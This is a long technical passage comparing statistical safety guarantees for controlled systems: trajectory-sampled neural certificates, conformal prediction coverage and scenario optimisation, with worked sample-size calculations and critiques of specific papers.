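Without a Lipschitz constant, a certificate tested at random states may still fail in a small region, and far more trajectories may enter that region than its volume suggests.

Suppose a car drives along a corridor 100 metres long. The certificate's condition holds everywhere except in a strip 10 centimetres long that spans the corridor's width 90 metres from the entrance, where the controller steers into the wall. The strip makes up 0.1% of the corridor, so a test on uniformly sampled states could correctly certify ε = 0.0011. But every car that starts before the strip must cross it, so if the run is long enough, 90% of random starts end in a crash.

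The risk of entering the bad region depends on how much the trajectories bunch together. If the states at every step were spread as evenly as the test samples, the risk over 100 steps would be at most 100ε. But a stabilising controller brings states closer together. Suppose it halves the spread of the trajectories in each of nine coordinates. They then occupy 1/512 of their original volume, and a region with 0.0001 of the original volume can contain about 5% of them. After another halving, it can contain them all. The better the controller is at bringing trajectories together, the less useful the volume of a bad region is for predicting how many runs will enter it.

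### Sampling whole trajectories

The remedy is to treat a whole trajectory as one sample. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) draw random starting states, run the system for T steps from each, and train a neural certificate V on the resulting trajectories. For safety, V must be at most zero on the starting set and positive on the unsafe set. Any rise in V at each step must be less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the starting set and its lowest value on the unsafe set. If V stays within this limit at all T steps of a trajectory, it can't rise enough for the trajectory to reach the unsafe set.

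A sample counts as a violation if the trajectory breaks the limit at any step. The resulting ε bounds the chance that a new trajectory ever breaks the limit, and so also the chance that it becomes unsafe. In the corridor, almost every sampled trajectory would reveal the strip.

The algorithm trains the certificate on the same trajectories, so it keeps a list of the influential ones, much as Pick-to-Learn does. It follows the gradient of the worst trajectory on the list, and adds a trajectory from outside only if that trajectory has a higher loss and its gradient points in a conflicting direction. The number of trajectories on the list determines ε. If the final loss is too high, the algorithm discards the listed trajectories, still includes them in the count, and trains again. The bound contains neither the state dimension nor a Lipschitz constant.

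Rickard and colleagues compared their method with the Lipschitz method of Nejati and others on a two-dimensional electric motor. The Lipschitz method took 257,149 pairs of successive states and about 12 minutes to certify that every trajectory is safe, with 99% confidence. Rickard and colleagues' method took 1,000 trajectories and 0.9 seconds to certify, with the same confidence, that at most 1% of trajectories are unsafe. The difference in data is smaller than it looks, because 1,000 trajectories would contain 100,000 transitions if each had 100 steps, as in their main benchmark. In four dimensions, the Lipschitz method guaranteed a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰ even with 10¹⁹ samples, while their method gave ε = 0.02 at β = 10⁻⁵ with 1,000 trajectories.

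For someone who only wants to know how often the system fails, the certificate is an expensive detour. Counting unsafe trajectories directly needs no certificate, and Rickard and colleagues report both bounds for 1,000 trajectories at β = 10⁻⁵:

| System | ε with a certificate | ε from counting failures | Time with a certificate | Time for counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, safe | 0.044 | 0.011 | about 2 hours | 6 seconds |
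| Eight dimensions, safe | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.3 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Two dimensions, partly unsafe | 0.387 | 0.038 | about 9 hours | 4.4 seconds |

In the partly unsafe system, about 1.3% of trajectories failed. The direct bound is three times that rate, and the certificate's bound is about thirty times. The certificate's bound is looser because training had to discard many trajectories, and each one adds to the count used to compute the bound. In return, the engineer gets a function of the state, which Rickard and colleagues hope to use later for designing controllers.

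Their implementation also leaves a gap because it checks the conditions on the starting and unsafe sets only at a dense set of fixed points. These conditions do not involve the dynamics, so the statistical bound does not include them. A dense set is easy to produce in two dimensions but not in eight. Since the weights of V are known, a solver could in principle check these conditions at every state.

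### Guarantees for one step at a time

Sampling whole trajectories requires a fixed horizon and a system that can be run for that long. Wu and colleagues instead certify a single step, for systems with unknown dynamics, an unknown noise distribution and no known Lipschitz constant. They guarantee, with confidence 1 − β, that for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set, the next state stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α₂.

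In the simplest version, each sample is a random state and the state that follows it. A scenario program fits a barrier function to these samples and gives an upper bound ε on the probability that a random pair of state and disturbance violates the barrier condition. By Markov's inequality, the states at which the condition fails with probability above α₂ make up at most ε/α₂ of the set. With ε = 0.0001 and α₂ = 0.01, at least 99% of states have a one-step failure probability of at most 1%. Other versions draw many disturbances at each state, which requires a simulator that can return to the same state repeatedly.

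Wu and colleagues suggest applying the guarantee again at every step while the system runs. They acknowledge that this does not make every trajectory safe, which they consider infeasible for a black-box stochastic system. But they argue that whenever the system is in the safe set, its current state is very likely, as measured by volume, to be one where the guarantee holds. A controller that gathers its trajectories in one place can still keep the system among the remaining 1% of states, because a region's share of the volume is not the probability that the system is in that region.

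Small failure probabilities also accumulate. Even if the system visits only good states, a 1% limit on the risk per step guarantees only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. Raising this to 99% requires α₂ = 0.0001, which gives ε = 10⁻⁶ if α₁ stays at 1%. At β = 10⁻⁶, this takes at least 13.8 million sampled steps. The same number of simulated steps would cover 138,149 rollouts of 100 steps each, and if all of them are safe, the chance of failing during a run from a random start is at most 0.01%.

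## What conformal prediction guarantees, on average and for one calibration set

Conformal prediction needs no Lipschitz constant. It uses the scores of a set of test rollouts to set a limit that the next rollout's score will probably not exceed. Setting this limit at a probability of 99% takes 99 rollouts, whereas the zero-failure rule takes 1,375 to certify a failure rate of 1% at β = 10⁻⁶. Conformal prediction needs fewer rollouts only because the two probabilities mean different things.

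### A threshold from ranked scores

The engineer fixes the controller and chooses a nonconformity score R, a number that is larger when a rollout is worse. For the three cars, a natural choice is R = −J, the negative of the narrowest clearance, which is zero or positive exactly when the cars collide. The engineer also fixes a nominal error rate α, draws N random starting states, rolls each one out and records the scores. These rollouts are the calibration set. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest score, where

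k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The engineer then declares that the score of a fresh rollout will not exceed τ.

With N = 99 and α = 0.01, k is 99, so τ is the largest calibration score. If the narrowest clearance in the 99 runs was 0.04 metres, the engineer declares that the next run will also have a clearance of at least 0.04 metres. With fewer than 99 runs, k is larger than N and the method returns τ = ∞, which gives no information because every score satisfies it. In general, N must be at least (1 − α)/α for τ to be finite.

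The score can also be a prediction error. If a network forecasts a pedestrian's path over 50 time steps, R can be the largest distance between the forecast and actual positions at any step. A robot that leaves an extra distance τ around the forecast path is then protected at all 50 steps together. If each step instead had its own threshold with α = 0.01, at least one of the 50 could fail up to half the time.

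Split conformal prediction uses one part of the data to train the network and a separate part to calibrate the threshold. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both purposes, but must retrain the network for every candidate value of the predicted quantity. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore use only the split version in their survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*.

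### The ranking proof

Put the fresh score together with the N calibration scores. If all N + 1 rollouts are independent and come from the same distribution, the fresh score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, from smallest to largest. (The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the scores leaves their joint distribution unchanged.) If the fresh score is above τ, at least k calibration scores are below it, so it ranks k + 1 or higher. If it is below τ, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it, and it ranks among the k smallest. The declaration is therefore correct with probability

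k/(N + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(N + 1), so the method is not much more conservative on average than α requires.

This property is marginal coverage. Its probability is over the draw of both the calibration set and the fresh rollout. If a factory calibrates each robot with its own 99 runs and then runs each robot once more, on average at most 1% of the robots will exceed their thresholds. But if an engineer calibrates once and uses the same τ for a year, a threshold that came out too low stays too low for every run.

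### When the threshold lands on the unsafe side

Suppose one of the 99 runs ends in a collision with J = −0.02. The threshold τ is then 0.02, and the engineer can declare only that the next run's clearance will be at least −0.02, which means that no two cars will come within 0.23 metres of each other. This declaration has the promised 99% coverage but does not certify safety, because a collision occurs at 0.25 metres. If the controller crashed in half of its runs, τ would be higher still, but coverage would remain 99% because the threshold adapts to the data. Coverage therefore does not estimate how often the controller is safe, and Coppola and Mazo base their objection to conformal safety certificates on this distinction.

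Lindemann and colleagues therefore count a property as verified only if τ is negative, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. The engineer can then reverse the sign of the score and calibrate again to test whether the property fails with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 0.05, both tests will usually be inconclusive for a controller that crashes in 10% of its runs.

Even a negative τ is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A controller that fails in 2% of runs has a 13.5% chance of completing 99 runs without a failure. About one such test in seven would therefore give a negative τ and appear to certify 99% safety, when the true figure is 98%. Marginal coverage still holds, because in the other tests τ is in the unsafe range and covers most of the crashes as well.

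### How coverage varies between calibration sets

For continuous scores, one can work out exactly how much the coverage varies. Let F(r) be the probability that a fresh score is at most r. The coverage of a threshold τ is then F(τ). Applying F to the calibration scores gives N independent numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, in the same order as before, so F(τ) is the k-th smallest of N uniform random numbers. That number is at most c exactly when at least k of the N are at most c, which gives

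Pr(coverage ≤ c) = Σⱼ₌ₖᴺ C(N, j) cʲ (1 − c)ᴺ⁻ʲ.

This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1. Its mean is k/(N + 1), matching the ranking proof, and its standard deviation is about √(α(1 − α)/N), so halving the spread takes four times as many samples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that without continuity the Beta distribution is still a lower bound on the coverage. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that measuring coverage on a finite test set adds random error to this spread.

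For N = 99 and α = 0.01, the sum has a single term, c⁹⁹. The average coverage is 99%, but the chance that a particular calibration set gives less than 99% is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. One set in twenty gives less than 97%. The coverage that an engineer can claim at β = 10⁻⁶ is the solution of c⁹⁹ = 10⁻⁶, which is c = 0.87, so up to 13% of fresh runs may exceed the threshold.

Larger calibration sets at the same α give these figures:

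| Calibration runs N | Threshold τ | Sets with coverage below 99% | Coverage claimable at β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | largest score | 37% | 87.0% |
| 999 | 10th largest | 46% | 96.8% |
| 9,999 | 100th largest | 49% | 98.5% |

As the calibration set grows, shortfalls in coverage get smaller, but the share of sets that fall short rises towards one half because the distribution of coverage becomes more symmetrical around its mean. To make it rare for the error rate to exceed what the application can accept, the engineer has to set α below that level.

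*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration samples for most purposes. At α = 0.1, the error rate then has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, which few users would mind. With the same number of samples at α = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the error rate could be more than three times its nominal value. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), which calibrates a threshold for detecting unfamiliar situations during control, uses the Beta distribution to judge how much data a new application needs.

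### A guarantee for the set actually drawn

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) turns this variation into a guarantee with two probabilities, of the same form as the scenario and holdout bounds. Let m = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋, rounded down, so that τ is the m-th largest calibration score. Now consider the level that a fresh score exceeds with probability ε. The threshold falls below this level only if at most m − 1 of the N calibration scores are above it. With probability at least 1 − β over calibration sets, the coverage is therefore at least 1 − ε, provided that

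Bin(m − 1; N, ε) ≤ β.

For continuous scores, the guarantee holds only if this condition does. Vovk calls the property training-conditional validity, and others call it training-conditional or calibration-conditional coverage. Vovk shows that his result follows from the theory of tolerance regions. Statisticians developed that theory in the 1940s, before conformal prediction existed, and already distinguished average coverage from coverage at a stated confidence.

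To guarantee 99% coverage at β = 10⁻⁶ with as few samples as possible, the engineer uses the largest score as the threshold τ. Then m = 1, and the condition becomes the zero-failure rule, which requires N = 1,375. The nominal error rate is then 1/1,376, or 0.07%, although the engineer claims only that the error rate is at most 1%. With 3,260 samples, τ can be the tenth-largest score. The 99-sample method uses fewer samples only because its guarantee is weaker, and it would need just as many for the same confidence.

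The simpler formulas require more samples. Vovk's first version sets ε to α plus the same Hoeffding margin as in a holdout test, so ε = 0.01 at β = 10⁻⁶ again requires at least 69,078 samples. Vovk's second version, for small error rates, requires about 3,400. Lindemann and colleagues present recipes of both kinds and refer readers elsewhere for the exact calculation.

Vovk compares his bound with the holdout estimate. The main difference is that the holdout bound uses the number of errors counted, while the conformal bound uses roughly the number expected, αN, which the engineer fixes in advance. He says several researchers have found the holdout estimate surprisingly hard to beat. He leaves open whether full conformal prediction has a similar guarantee for a single training set. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) examines this question for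 methods beyond the split version.

Training-conditional coverage is still a property of a threshold that adapts to the calibration data. Coppola and Mazo illustrate this with a calibration set of two runs, each scored 1 if it fails and 0 if it is safe. The threshold is the smaller score, so the method predicts "safe" unless both runs fail, in which case it predicts "safe or failed". For this procedure, Vovk's theorem guarantees at least 50% coverage with 25% confidence. Suppose the controller fails in 60% of its runs. The prediction "safe" then has only 40% coverage. Both calibration runs fail with probability 36%, and the resulting prediction, "safe or failed", has 100% coverage because it cannot be wrong. The guarantee holds because 36% exceeds the required 25%, but the only informative prediction, "safe", has less than 50% coverage.

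An engineer can still build a sound safety test on the theorem by fixing α, ε and β beforehand and certifying the controller only if τ is negative. If the true failure rate is above ε, any negative threshold has coverage below 1 − ε, because all failing runs have scores above it. Vovk's guarantee limits the probability of coverage that low to β, so the probability of a false certificate is also at most β. With 1,375 runs and the largest score as the threshold, τ is negative exactly when no run failed, so this is the same as the zero-failure test. But the threshold also bounds the clearance, which at the same confidence will be −τ or more in at least 99% of fresh runs.

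### Coverage is also an average over conditions

Neither kind of coverage applies to each starting state separately. In Vovk's example, a predictor is wrong for 10% of men and no women, so its users might object to an advertised error rate of 5%. The remedy is to calibrate each category separately, though Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples. At α = 0.01, each category needs at least 99 examples for its threshold to be finite.

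Going further, to a guarantee at every single input, is impossible without more assumptions. Vovk proves that a method that achieved 1 − α coverage at every input, for any distribution of the data, would have to return prediction sets of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. (Inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly are an exception.)

A single threshold can also make margins needlessly wide. If a sensor is accurate nearby and poor at long range, the long-range errors will determine τ, and a robot will keep an excessive distance from nearby objects. Lindemann and colleagues describe a method that divides each error by an estimate of its typical size under the same conditions and calibrates the ratio. The margin is then wide where errors tend to be large and narrow elsewhere. The coverage guarantee still holds only on average over conditions. It holds even if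 the estimate is poor, but the margins will then be too wide in some conditions and too narrow in others.

### Sensors and predictors

In one of two simulated examples in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, a robot has to pass within 0.6 units of two targets at set times, with 95% probability, using only noisy sensor readings of the target positions. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors. The planned path has to pass within 0.6 − τ of the sensed positions, so by the triangle inequality the robot comes within 0.6 of the true positions whenever neither error exceeds τ.

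Lindemann and colleagues repeated the calibration 500 times for each of three sample sizes and tested each threshold on a fresh reading. Coverage was 96.3% with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. The 94.7% result is consistent with the guaranteed 95%, because the standard error over 500 repetitions is about one percentage point. They note that their guarantee is marginal.

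The other example checks a neural network that predicts a robot's position ten steps ahead. The predicted positions should lie in a disk of radius 3, and the score is the squared distance from the centre minus 9, so a negative threshold verifies the property. With α = 0.05, the average threshold was −0.51 for 100 samples, −0.75 for 500 and −0.81 for 1,000, the last of which puts the limit about 0.14 inside the edge of the disk. Larger calibration sets gave a wider margin, probably because with 100 samples an occasional extreme score raises the threshold. Here too the claim is marginal coverage, and the measured rate was about 96%. The claim covers only the network's output, and the test does not show how a controller that relied on these predictions would behave.

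### Designing feedback with conformal regions

Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues use calibration to design a controller in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*. Their example is a simple system with a position and a velocity, disturbed by noise of unknown distribution over 100 time steps. The state must stay within about 3.16 of the origin with probability 95%, and the control input must stay between −1 and 1 with the same probability.

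The method divides the motion into a planned path and a random error around it, and uses a feedback gain to pull the error back towards zero. A genetic algorithm first chooses the gain using 100 training sequences of noise. The gain must be final before calibration, because fitting it to the calibration data would make the calibration scores dependent on one another. Another 100 sequences are then used to measure the largest error over the whole run, which gives thresholds of 0.58 for the state and 0.13 for the feedback part of the input. The planner keeps the planned path inside the limits by these margins, so the real trajectory stays within the limits whenever the errors stay below their thresholds.

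In 10,000 new simulations, the state stayed within its limits in 99.11% of runs, and the input stayed within its limits in all of them. The rate for the state exceeded the required 95% because an error above 0.58 breaks a limit only if the planned path is near that limit and the error is towards it. These runs amount to a holdout test. With 89 failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is less than 1.5% at β = 10⁻⁶, which is much stronger than the guarantee from calibration.

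Vlahakis and colleagues claim 95% marginal coverage and compare their method with a scenario program for the same constraints, which needs at least 5,739 scenarios at β = 10⁻³ and would take over an hour to solve. The comparison is uneven because their 95% is an average over calibration sets, whereas the scenario program's guarantee holds with confidence 1 − β. At that confidence, 100 calibration sequences guarantee only about 86% coverage. They also give a Hoeffding correction that provides a guarantee with confidence 1 − β, but it requires more than 1,380 sequences at these settings.

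The exact binomial condition requires only 135 calibration sequences. With the largest score as the threshold, each constraint would then have 95% coverage at β = 10⁻³, although the planner would probably have to leave a wider margin. Adding the 100 training sequences brings the total to 235, which is still less than a twentieth of what the scenario program needs. Most of the saving in this example is therefore real, and it comes from choosing the feedback gain beforehand on separate data, so that calibration only has to set the thresholds.

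## Whether scenario and conformal guarantees are the same

A conformal threshold is the solution of a scenario program with one decision variable. Suppose an engineer has N calibration scores Rᵢ, one per rollout, discards the k largest and solves

minimise g, subject to Rᵢ ≤ g for the remaining N − k scores.

From here on, k again counts discarded samples or failures, not a rank. The solution is the largest remaining score, which is the (k + 1)-th largest of all N. A conformal method with nominal error rate α picks the same score if k = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋ − 1.

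The guarantees also match. With one decision variable, the combinatorial factor in Campi and Garatti's discarding bound is 1, so a fresh score exceeds the threshold with probability at most ε, at confidence 1 − β, whenever Bin(k; N, ε) ≤ β. Vovk's condition for training-conditional coverage is the same inequality. With 3,260 rollouts and k = 9, both give ε = 0.01 at β = 10⁻⁶. This k corresponds to nine discarded constraints in the scenario program and a nominal conformal error rate of 10/3,261, or about 0.31%. For continuous scores, the condition is exact in both theories, so neither is more conservative on this problem.

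Lin and Bansal proved this reduction in a 2023 paper and believed they were the first to do so. O'Sullivan and colleagues also call their 2025 result the first formal connection between the two fields. They treat the earlier paper as a comparison within one application and object to how it chooses k. Everything above assumes that the engineer fixes k before seeing the scores, and most of the dispute is about what happens when the engineer chooses k afterwards.

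### What each theory proves about the other

O'Sullivan and colleagues use conformal prediction to derive a result about fully supported convex scenario programs with d variables and no discarded samples. To judge a fresh sample, they consider how they would solve the program with all N + 1 samples, and score each sample by how close the solution comes to violating that sample's constraint. The samples that give the d support constraints have the highest scores because those constraints hold with equality.

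If the original design satisfies the fresh sample, adding that sample changes nothing. The d support constraints then rank above it, and a conformal method with α = d/(N + 1) accepts it. If the original design violates the fresh sample, that sample becomes one of the d support constraints of the larger program, and the method rejects it. The method therefore accepts exactly the samples that the design satisfies, so by the coverage theorem, the design's average violation probability is at most d/(N + 1).

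For the narrowest strip around 1,650 points, which has three support constraints, this average is 3/1,651, or 0.18%. From the average alone, Markov's inequality gives only an 18% upper bound on the probability that a particular strip misses more than 1% of the distribution. The scenario theorem puts that probability at about 10⁻⁵.

In the other direction, they start from the result of Romao and colleagues on discarding support constraints in batches of d. If the engineer discards k samples this way, the average violation probability is at most

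(k + d)/(N + 1).

For a threshold, d = 1 and the average violation probability is exactly (k + 1)/(N + 1), which is the marginal coverage guarantee. The full distribution of the violation probability gives the training-conditional coverage guarantee.

For other ways of discarding, O'Sullivan and colleagues multiply the average by the same factor, C(k+d−1, k), that appears in Campi and Garatti's bound. The result is valid but can be useless. With ten variables, 50 discards and 14,700 samples, the upper bound on the average violation probability is about 51 million. For the same program, the confidence bound gives a violation probability of 0.01 or less except with probability 10⁻⁶, so the average is at most 0.010001.

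Some correction is necessary, though. Suppose an engineer draws N numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then drops one to get the shortest interval around the rest. The numbers divide the range into N + 1 gaps, which average 1/(N + 1) each. The interval always leaves out the two outermost gaps. It also leaves out the larger of the next two, because the engineer chooses which end to shorten, and that larger gap averages 1.5/(N + 1). The total left out therefore averages 3.5/(N + 1), whereas the formula without the factor gives 3/(N + 1) for k = 1 and d = 2. If the engineer had decided beforehand to drop the largest number, the average would be exactly 3/(N + 1).

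*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization: Discarded Constraints and Modular Risk Allocation* (Calafiore, 2026) extends the averaging argument to designs that need not be convex. Suppose an algorithm discards k of N samples and at most ζ of the rest determine the design, so that removing any other sample leaves it unchanged. If we add a fresh sample that the original design violates and rerun the algorithm, the fresh sample must be either discarded or one of those that determine the new design. Otherwise, the design would be unchanged and would satisfy the fresh sample. All N + 1 samples are equally likely to be the fresh one, so the average violation probability is at most (k + ζ)/(N + 1).

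The stability condition excludes the shortest-interval rule with ζ = 2. For example, the shortest interval containing three of the numbers 0, 1, 5 and 7 runs from 0 to 5. Removing the 1, which lies inside that interval, changes the interval, since the shortest one containing two of the remaining three numbers runs from 5 to 7. Calafiore warns that arbitrary ways of removing samples may not meet the condition. He also says that his result is mainly a new interpretation and that it bounds only the average.

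He also gives a bound for controllers that need several thresholds, such as one for each step of a forecast. If threshold j has a violation probability of at most εⱼ with confidence 1 − βⱼ, then the probability that any threshold is violated is at most Σεⱼ, with confidence at least 1 − Σβⱼ. This holds even if the errors are dependent. An engineer can therefore decide where along the forecast to accept more risk.

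Calafiore tests this on a four-step forecast with 120 calibration runs. The three designs in the table have the same total violation bound, 0.22, and discard six scores in total. In each, a planner looks for the largest constant input that keeps the forecast below a limit after subtracting the margins.

| More risk allowed | Confidence | Average chance of leaving the forecast band | Average input chosen | Average chance of breaking the limit |
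|---|---|---|---|---|
| At later steps | 92.6% | 6.2% | 0.349 | 1.7% |
| Evenly | 91.0% | 6.1% | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| At earlier steps | 92.6% | 6.3% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

The bound of 22% is more than three times the real risk, mostly because the calibration set is small. By the averaging formula, the four violation probabilities add up to 10/121, or 8.3%, on average. The difference between 8.3% and 22% comes from requiring about 92% confidence with 120 runs. Adding up the risks accounts for only about two percentage points of the gap between the bound and the real risk, because some runs break several thresholds at once. A single threshold on the largest error over the four steps gave a slightly tighter band, but with the same margin at every step.

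### Setting the error rate after counting the failures

In their conformal proof, Lin and Bansal fix a safe set, roll out trajectories from N starting states in it and count k failures. They set α = (k + 1)/(N + 1), which makes the threshold the worst score among the safe runs, and apply the standard theorems as if they had chosen α in advance. They conclude that the safe fraction of the set follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1, that this fraction is at least (N − k)/(N + 1) on average over the calibration draws, and that the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β whenever Bin(k; N, ε) ≤ β.

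The claim about the Beta distribution cannot be right as stated, because the safe fraction of a fixed set is a fixed, unknown number. It has a distribution only in a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior distribution over failure rates. The Beta distribution describes the coverage of a threshold whose rank the engineer fixed beforehand.

The claim about the average is unreliable for any single test. After 99 clean runs, the formula (N − k)/(N + 1) gives a safe fraction of at least 99%, even if the controller passed by luck. In large tests, this value is above the true safe fraction about half the time.

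The claim about confidence is correct, but the proof does not establish it. Coppola and Mazo point out that the theorem requires the engineer to choose both α and ε in advance. O'Sullivan et al. and Dietrich et al. (2026) agree.

Coppola and Mazo go further, arguing that training-conditional conformal prediction cannot provide a valid confidence interval for a failure rate. They therefore call the safety guarantees of Lin and Bansal incorrect, along with those of a follow-up paper by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal and those of Vincent and colleagues. Coppola's doctoral dissertation, *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees* (2026), includes the critique as a chapter.

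Their evidence is the two-run example described earlier. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.6. If one run fails and the other is safe, the engineer might wrongly conclude, with 25% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.5. Coppola and Mazo checked such cases by simulating 50,000 calibration pairs at each of 99 values of ε. When the failure rate was above ε, the method reached its stated confidence only by predicting "safe or failed", which is uninformative.

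However, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Coppola and Mazo accept, behaves in the same way. For two runs at 25% confidence, it puts the failure rate at no more than 0.13 after no failures, 0.5 after one and 1 after two. If the true rate is 0.6, the bound is correct only after two failures, when it rules out no failure rate at all. This happens 36% of the time, which is enough for 25% confidence. A confidence level is not the probability that a claim is true given the observed data. The example therefore exposes a misreading of the conformal theorem, but it doesn't show that the theorem is useless for bounding failure rates.

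The conformal theorem is enough to prove Lin and Bansal's formula. For each count k, let εₖ be the bound that the formula gives, which rises with k. If the true failure rate is q, the bound is false only when εₖ is below q. Let k′ be the largest count for which this happens. The engineer doesn't know k′, but the theorem still applies to it because k′ depends only on q, N and β, not on the samples.

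If the test produces k′ failures or fewer, the (k′ + 1)-th largest score comes from a safe run. A threshold at that score covers only safe runs, so its coverage is at most 1 − q, which is less than 1 − εₖ′. By the theorem, coverage falls below 1 − εₖ′ with probability at most β, so the reported bound is false with probability at most β. There is no need to divide β among the possible counts, because every count that gives a false bound is k′ or less. Vincent and colleagues' short proof of the Clopper–Pearson bound has the same structure, with k* = k′ + 1.

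Lin and Bansal's scenario proof has the same gap as their conformal proof. As O'Sullivan and colleagues point out, its discarding algorithm removes every failed run, so the number removed is random, but the theorem Lin and Bansal cite requires that number to be fixed in advance. The same repair works, because one can apply the scenario theorem to k′ discards instead.

For a safe set fixed before the rollouts, then, the disputed formula is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and the certificates based on it are correct.

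### Trying many thresholds on the same samples

A more practical problem arises when the rollouts also help to choose the safe set. Lin and Bansal compute ε for many thresholds on the learned value Ṽ and suggest using the results to find a set that meets the target. They do not say whether they used separate rollouts for each threshold, but in either case, picking the set with the best result makes a false certificate more likely, as does picking the best of several controllers.

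This matters less when β is very small. Suppose 100 candidate sets all have failure rates just above the limit, and each is tested independently. At β = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. At Lin and Bansal's β of 10⁻¹⁶, it is at most 10⁻¹⁴. Their conclusions are safe in practice, even if they tried thousands of thresholds on one batch of samples. The same procedure would be unsound at the confidence levels common in hardware tests.

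An engineer can keep the overall β by dividing it among the thresholds, whether or not the tests share samples. One batch of rollouts drawn from the largest candidate set is enough, because the rollouts that start inside a smaller set are a random sample of that set. With 1,000 thresholds, ε = 0.0001 and an overall β of 10⁻⁶, each bound needs β = 10⁻⁹. This raises the number of clean rollouts needed inside the chosen set from 138,149 to 207,223. If failures are allowed and a million rollouts start inside the set, the permitted number of failures falls from 55 to 45. At an overall β of 10⁻¹⁶, the number of clean rollouts needed rises by 19%, from 368,396 to about 437,500.

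The other standard remedy is to test on fresh samples. The engineer uses one batch in any way, including to retrain the network, and then tests the chosen set once on a new batch at the full β. At ε = 0.0001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this takes at least 138,149 new rollouts, which is usually more than dividing β would require, but it also covers choices that nobody listed in advance. If the set fails and the engineer tests another, β has to be divided among the attempts.

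Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids both problems. Before sampling, the engineer lists the thresholds from the highest, which gives the smallest set, to the lowest. The engineer then computes each bound at the full β on the same rollouts, stops at the first bound above ε, and keeps the last set that passed. The procedure can certify a set whose true failure rate is above ε only if the first such set on the list passes, which happens with probability at most β. However, one unlucky result near the start ends the search. The smallest set must also contain enough rollouts to pass, which is at least 138,149 for ε = 0.0001 and β = 10⁻⁶.

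An engineer who fixes k instead of a list needs no correction. The threshold can be the (k + 1)-th highest learned value among the unsafe states in a sample of the whole region, as in the earlier discarding example. The resulting ε bounds the probability that a state drawn from the whole region is both unsafe and above the threshold. Dividing ε by the certified set's share of the region bounds the failure rate inside the set. If the set covers 70% of the region, a target of 0.0001 inside it requires ε = 0.00007. The engineer can measure that share by evaluating the network, without any rollouts.

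### The 2026 comparison

Dietrich and colleagues (2026) compare the holdout method, conformal prediction and scenario optimisation on the chaotic Duffing oscillator. They use 1,500 samples to fit an ellipse that should contain the system's future states. They test it on fresh samples at β = 10⁻⁹ and average the results over 50 trials.

| Test samples | ε, holdout | ε, conformal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
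| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

The conformal bounds are 24% and 15% higher than the holdout bounds, but they come from the same failure counts. By the binomial formula, the holdout figures correspond to about five and 52 test samples outside the ellipse. To make the conformal guarantee hold for whatever count they observe, Dietrich and colleagues divide β by the number of possible counts, which is 1,501 in the smaller test. This division accounts for the whole difference between the two columns.

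The division is unnecessary for the original ellipse, because the argument with k′ covers every count at once. But the conformal method also moves the boundary inwards to the outermost test sample still inside, and this smaller ellipse misses slightly more states. A bound computed from the observed count can therefore be false for the smaller ellipse with probability above β. For β = 10⁻⁹, the worst-case probability, calculated from the binomial distribution, is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing β by four would be enough to correct for this, and with 1,500 samples it would give an ε of about 0.024 instead of 0.0280.

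Dietrich and colleagues also conclude that conformal prediction needs more data than the other methods for a guarantee with two probabilities. Their evidence is a test with a target error rate of 5% and β = 10⁻⁹, using calibration sets of 1,047 and 72,347 samples. They chose these sizes to keep coverage within 5 and 0.5 percentage points of 95%, respectively. But they leave the nominal error rate at 5%, so coverage falls short of 95% in almost half of all calibration sets, however large, whereas the scenario program has to guarantee 95% coverage with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. A fair comparison requires a nominal error rate below 5% for conformal prediction.

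The scenario figures are also not the best possible, because Dietrich and colleagues use a simplified formula for the number of discards. The next table adds the exact binomial calculation, which gives the same answer for both methods:

| Samples | Method | Discarded | Coverage guaranteed at β = 10⁻⁹ | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,047 | Conformal, nominal rate 5% | 51 | 90.0% | 5.0% |
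| 1,047 | Scenario, simplified formula | 6 | 96.6% | 0.7% |
| 1,047 | Either, exact calculation | 15 | 95.1% | 1.5% |
| 72,347 | Conformal, nominal rate 5% | 3,616 | 94.5% | 5.0% |
| 72,347 | Scenario, simplified formula | 3,231 | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| 72,347 | Either, exact calculation | 3,270 | 95.0% | 4.5% |

With 1,047 samples, a conformal user gets the 95% guarantee by setting the nominal error rate to 16/1,048, or about 1.5%. Both methods need at least 405 samples for this guarantee, and at that size the threshold is the largest score. Conformal prediction therefore does not need more data than scenario optimisation.

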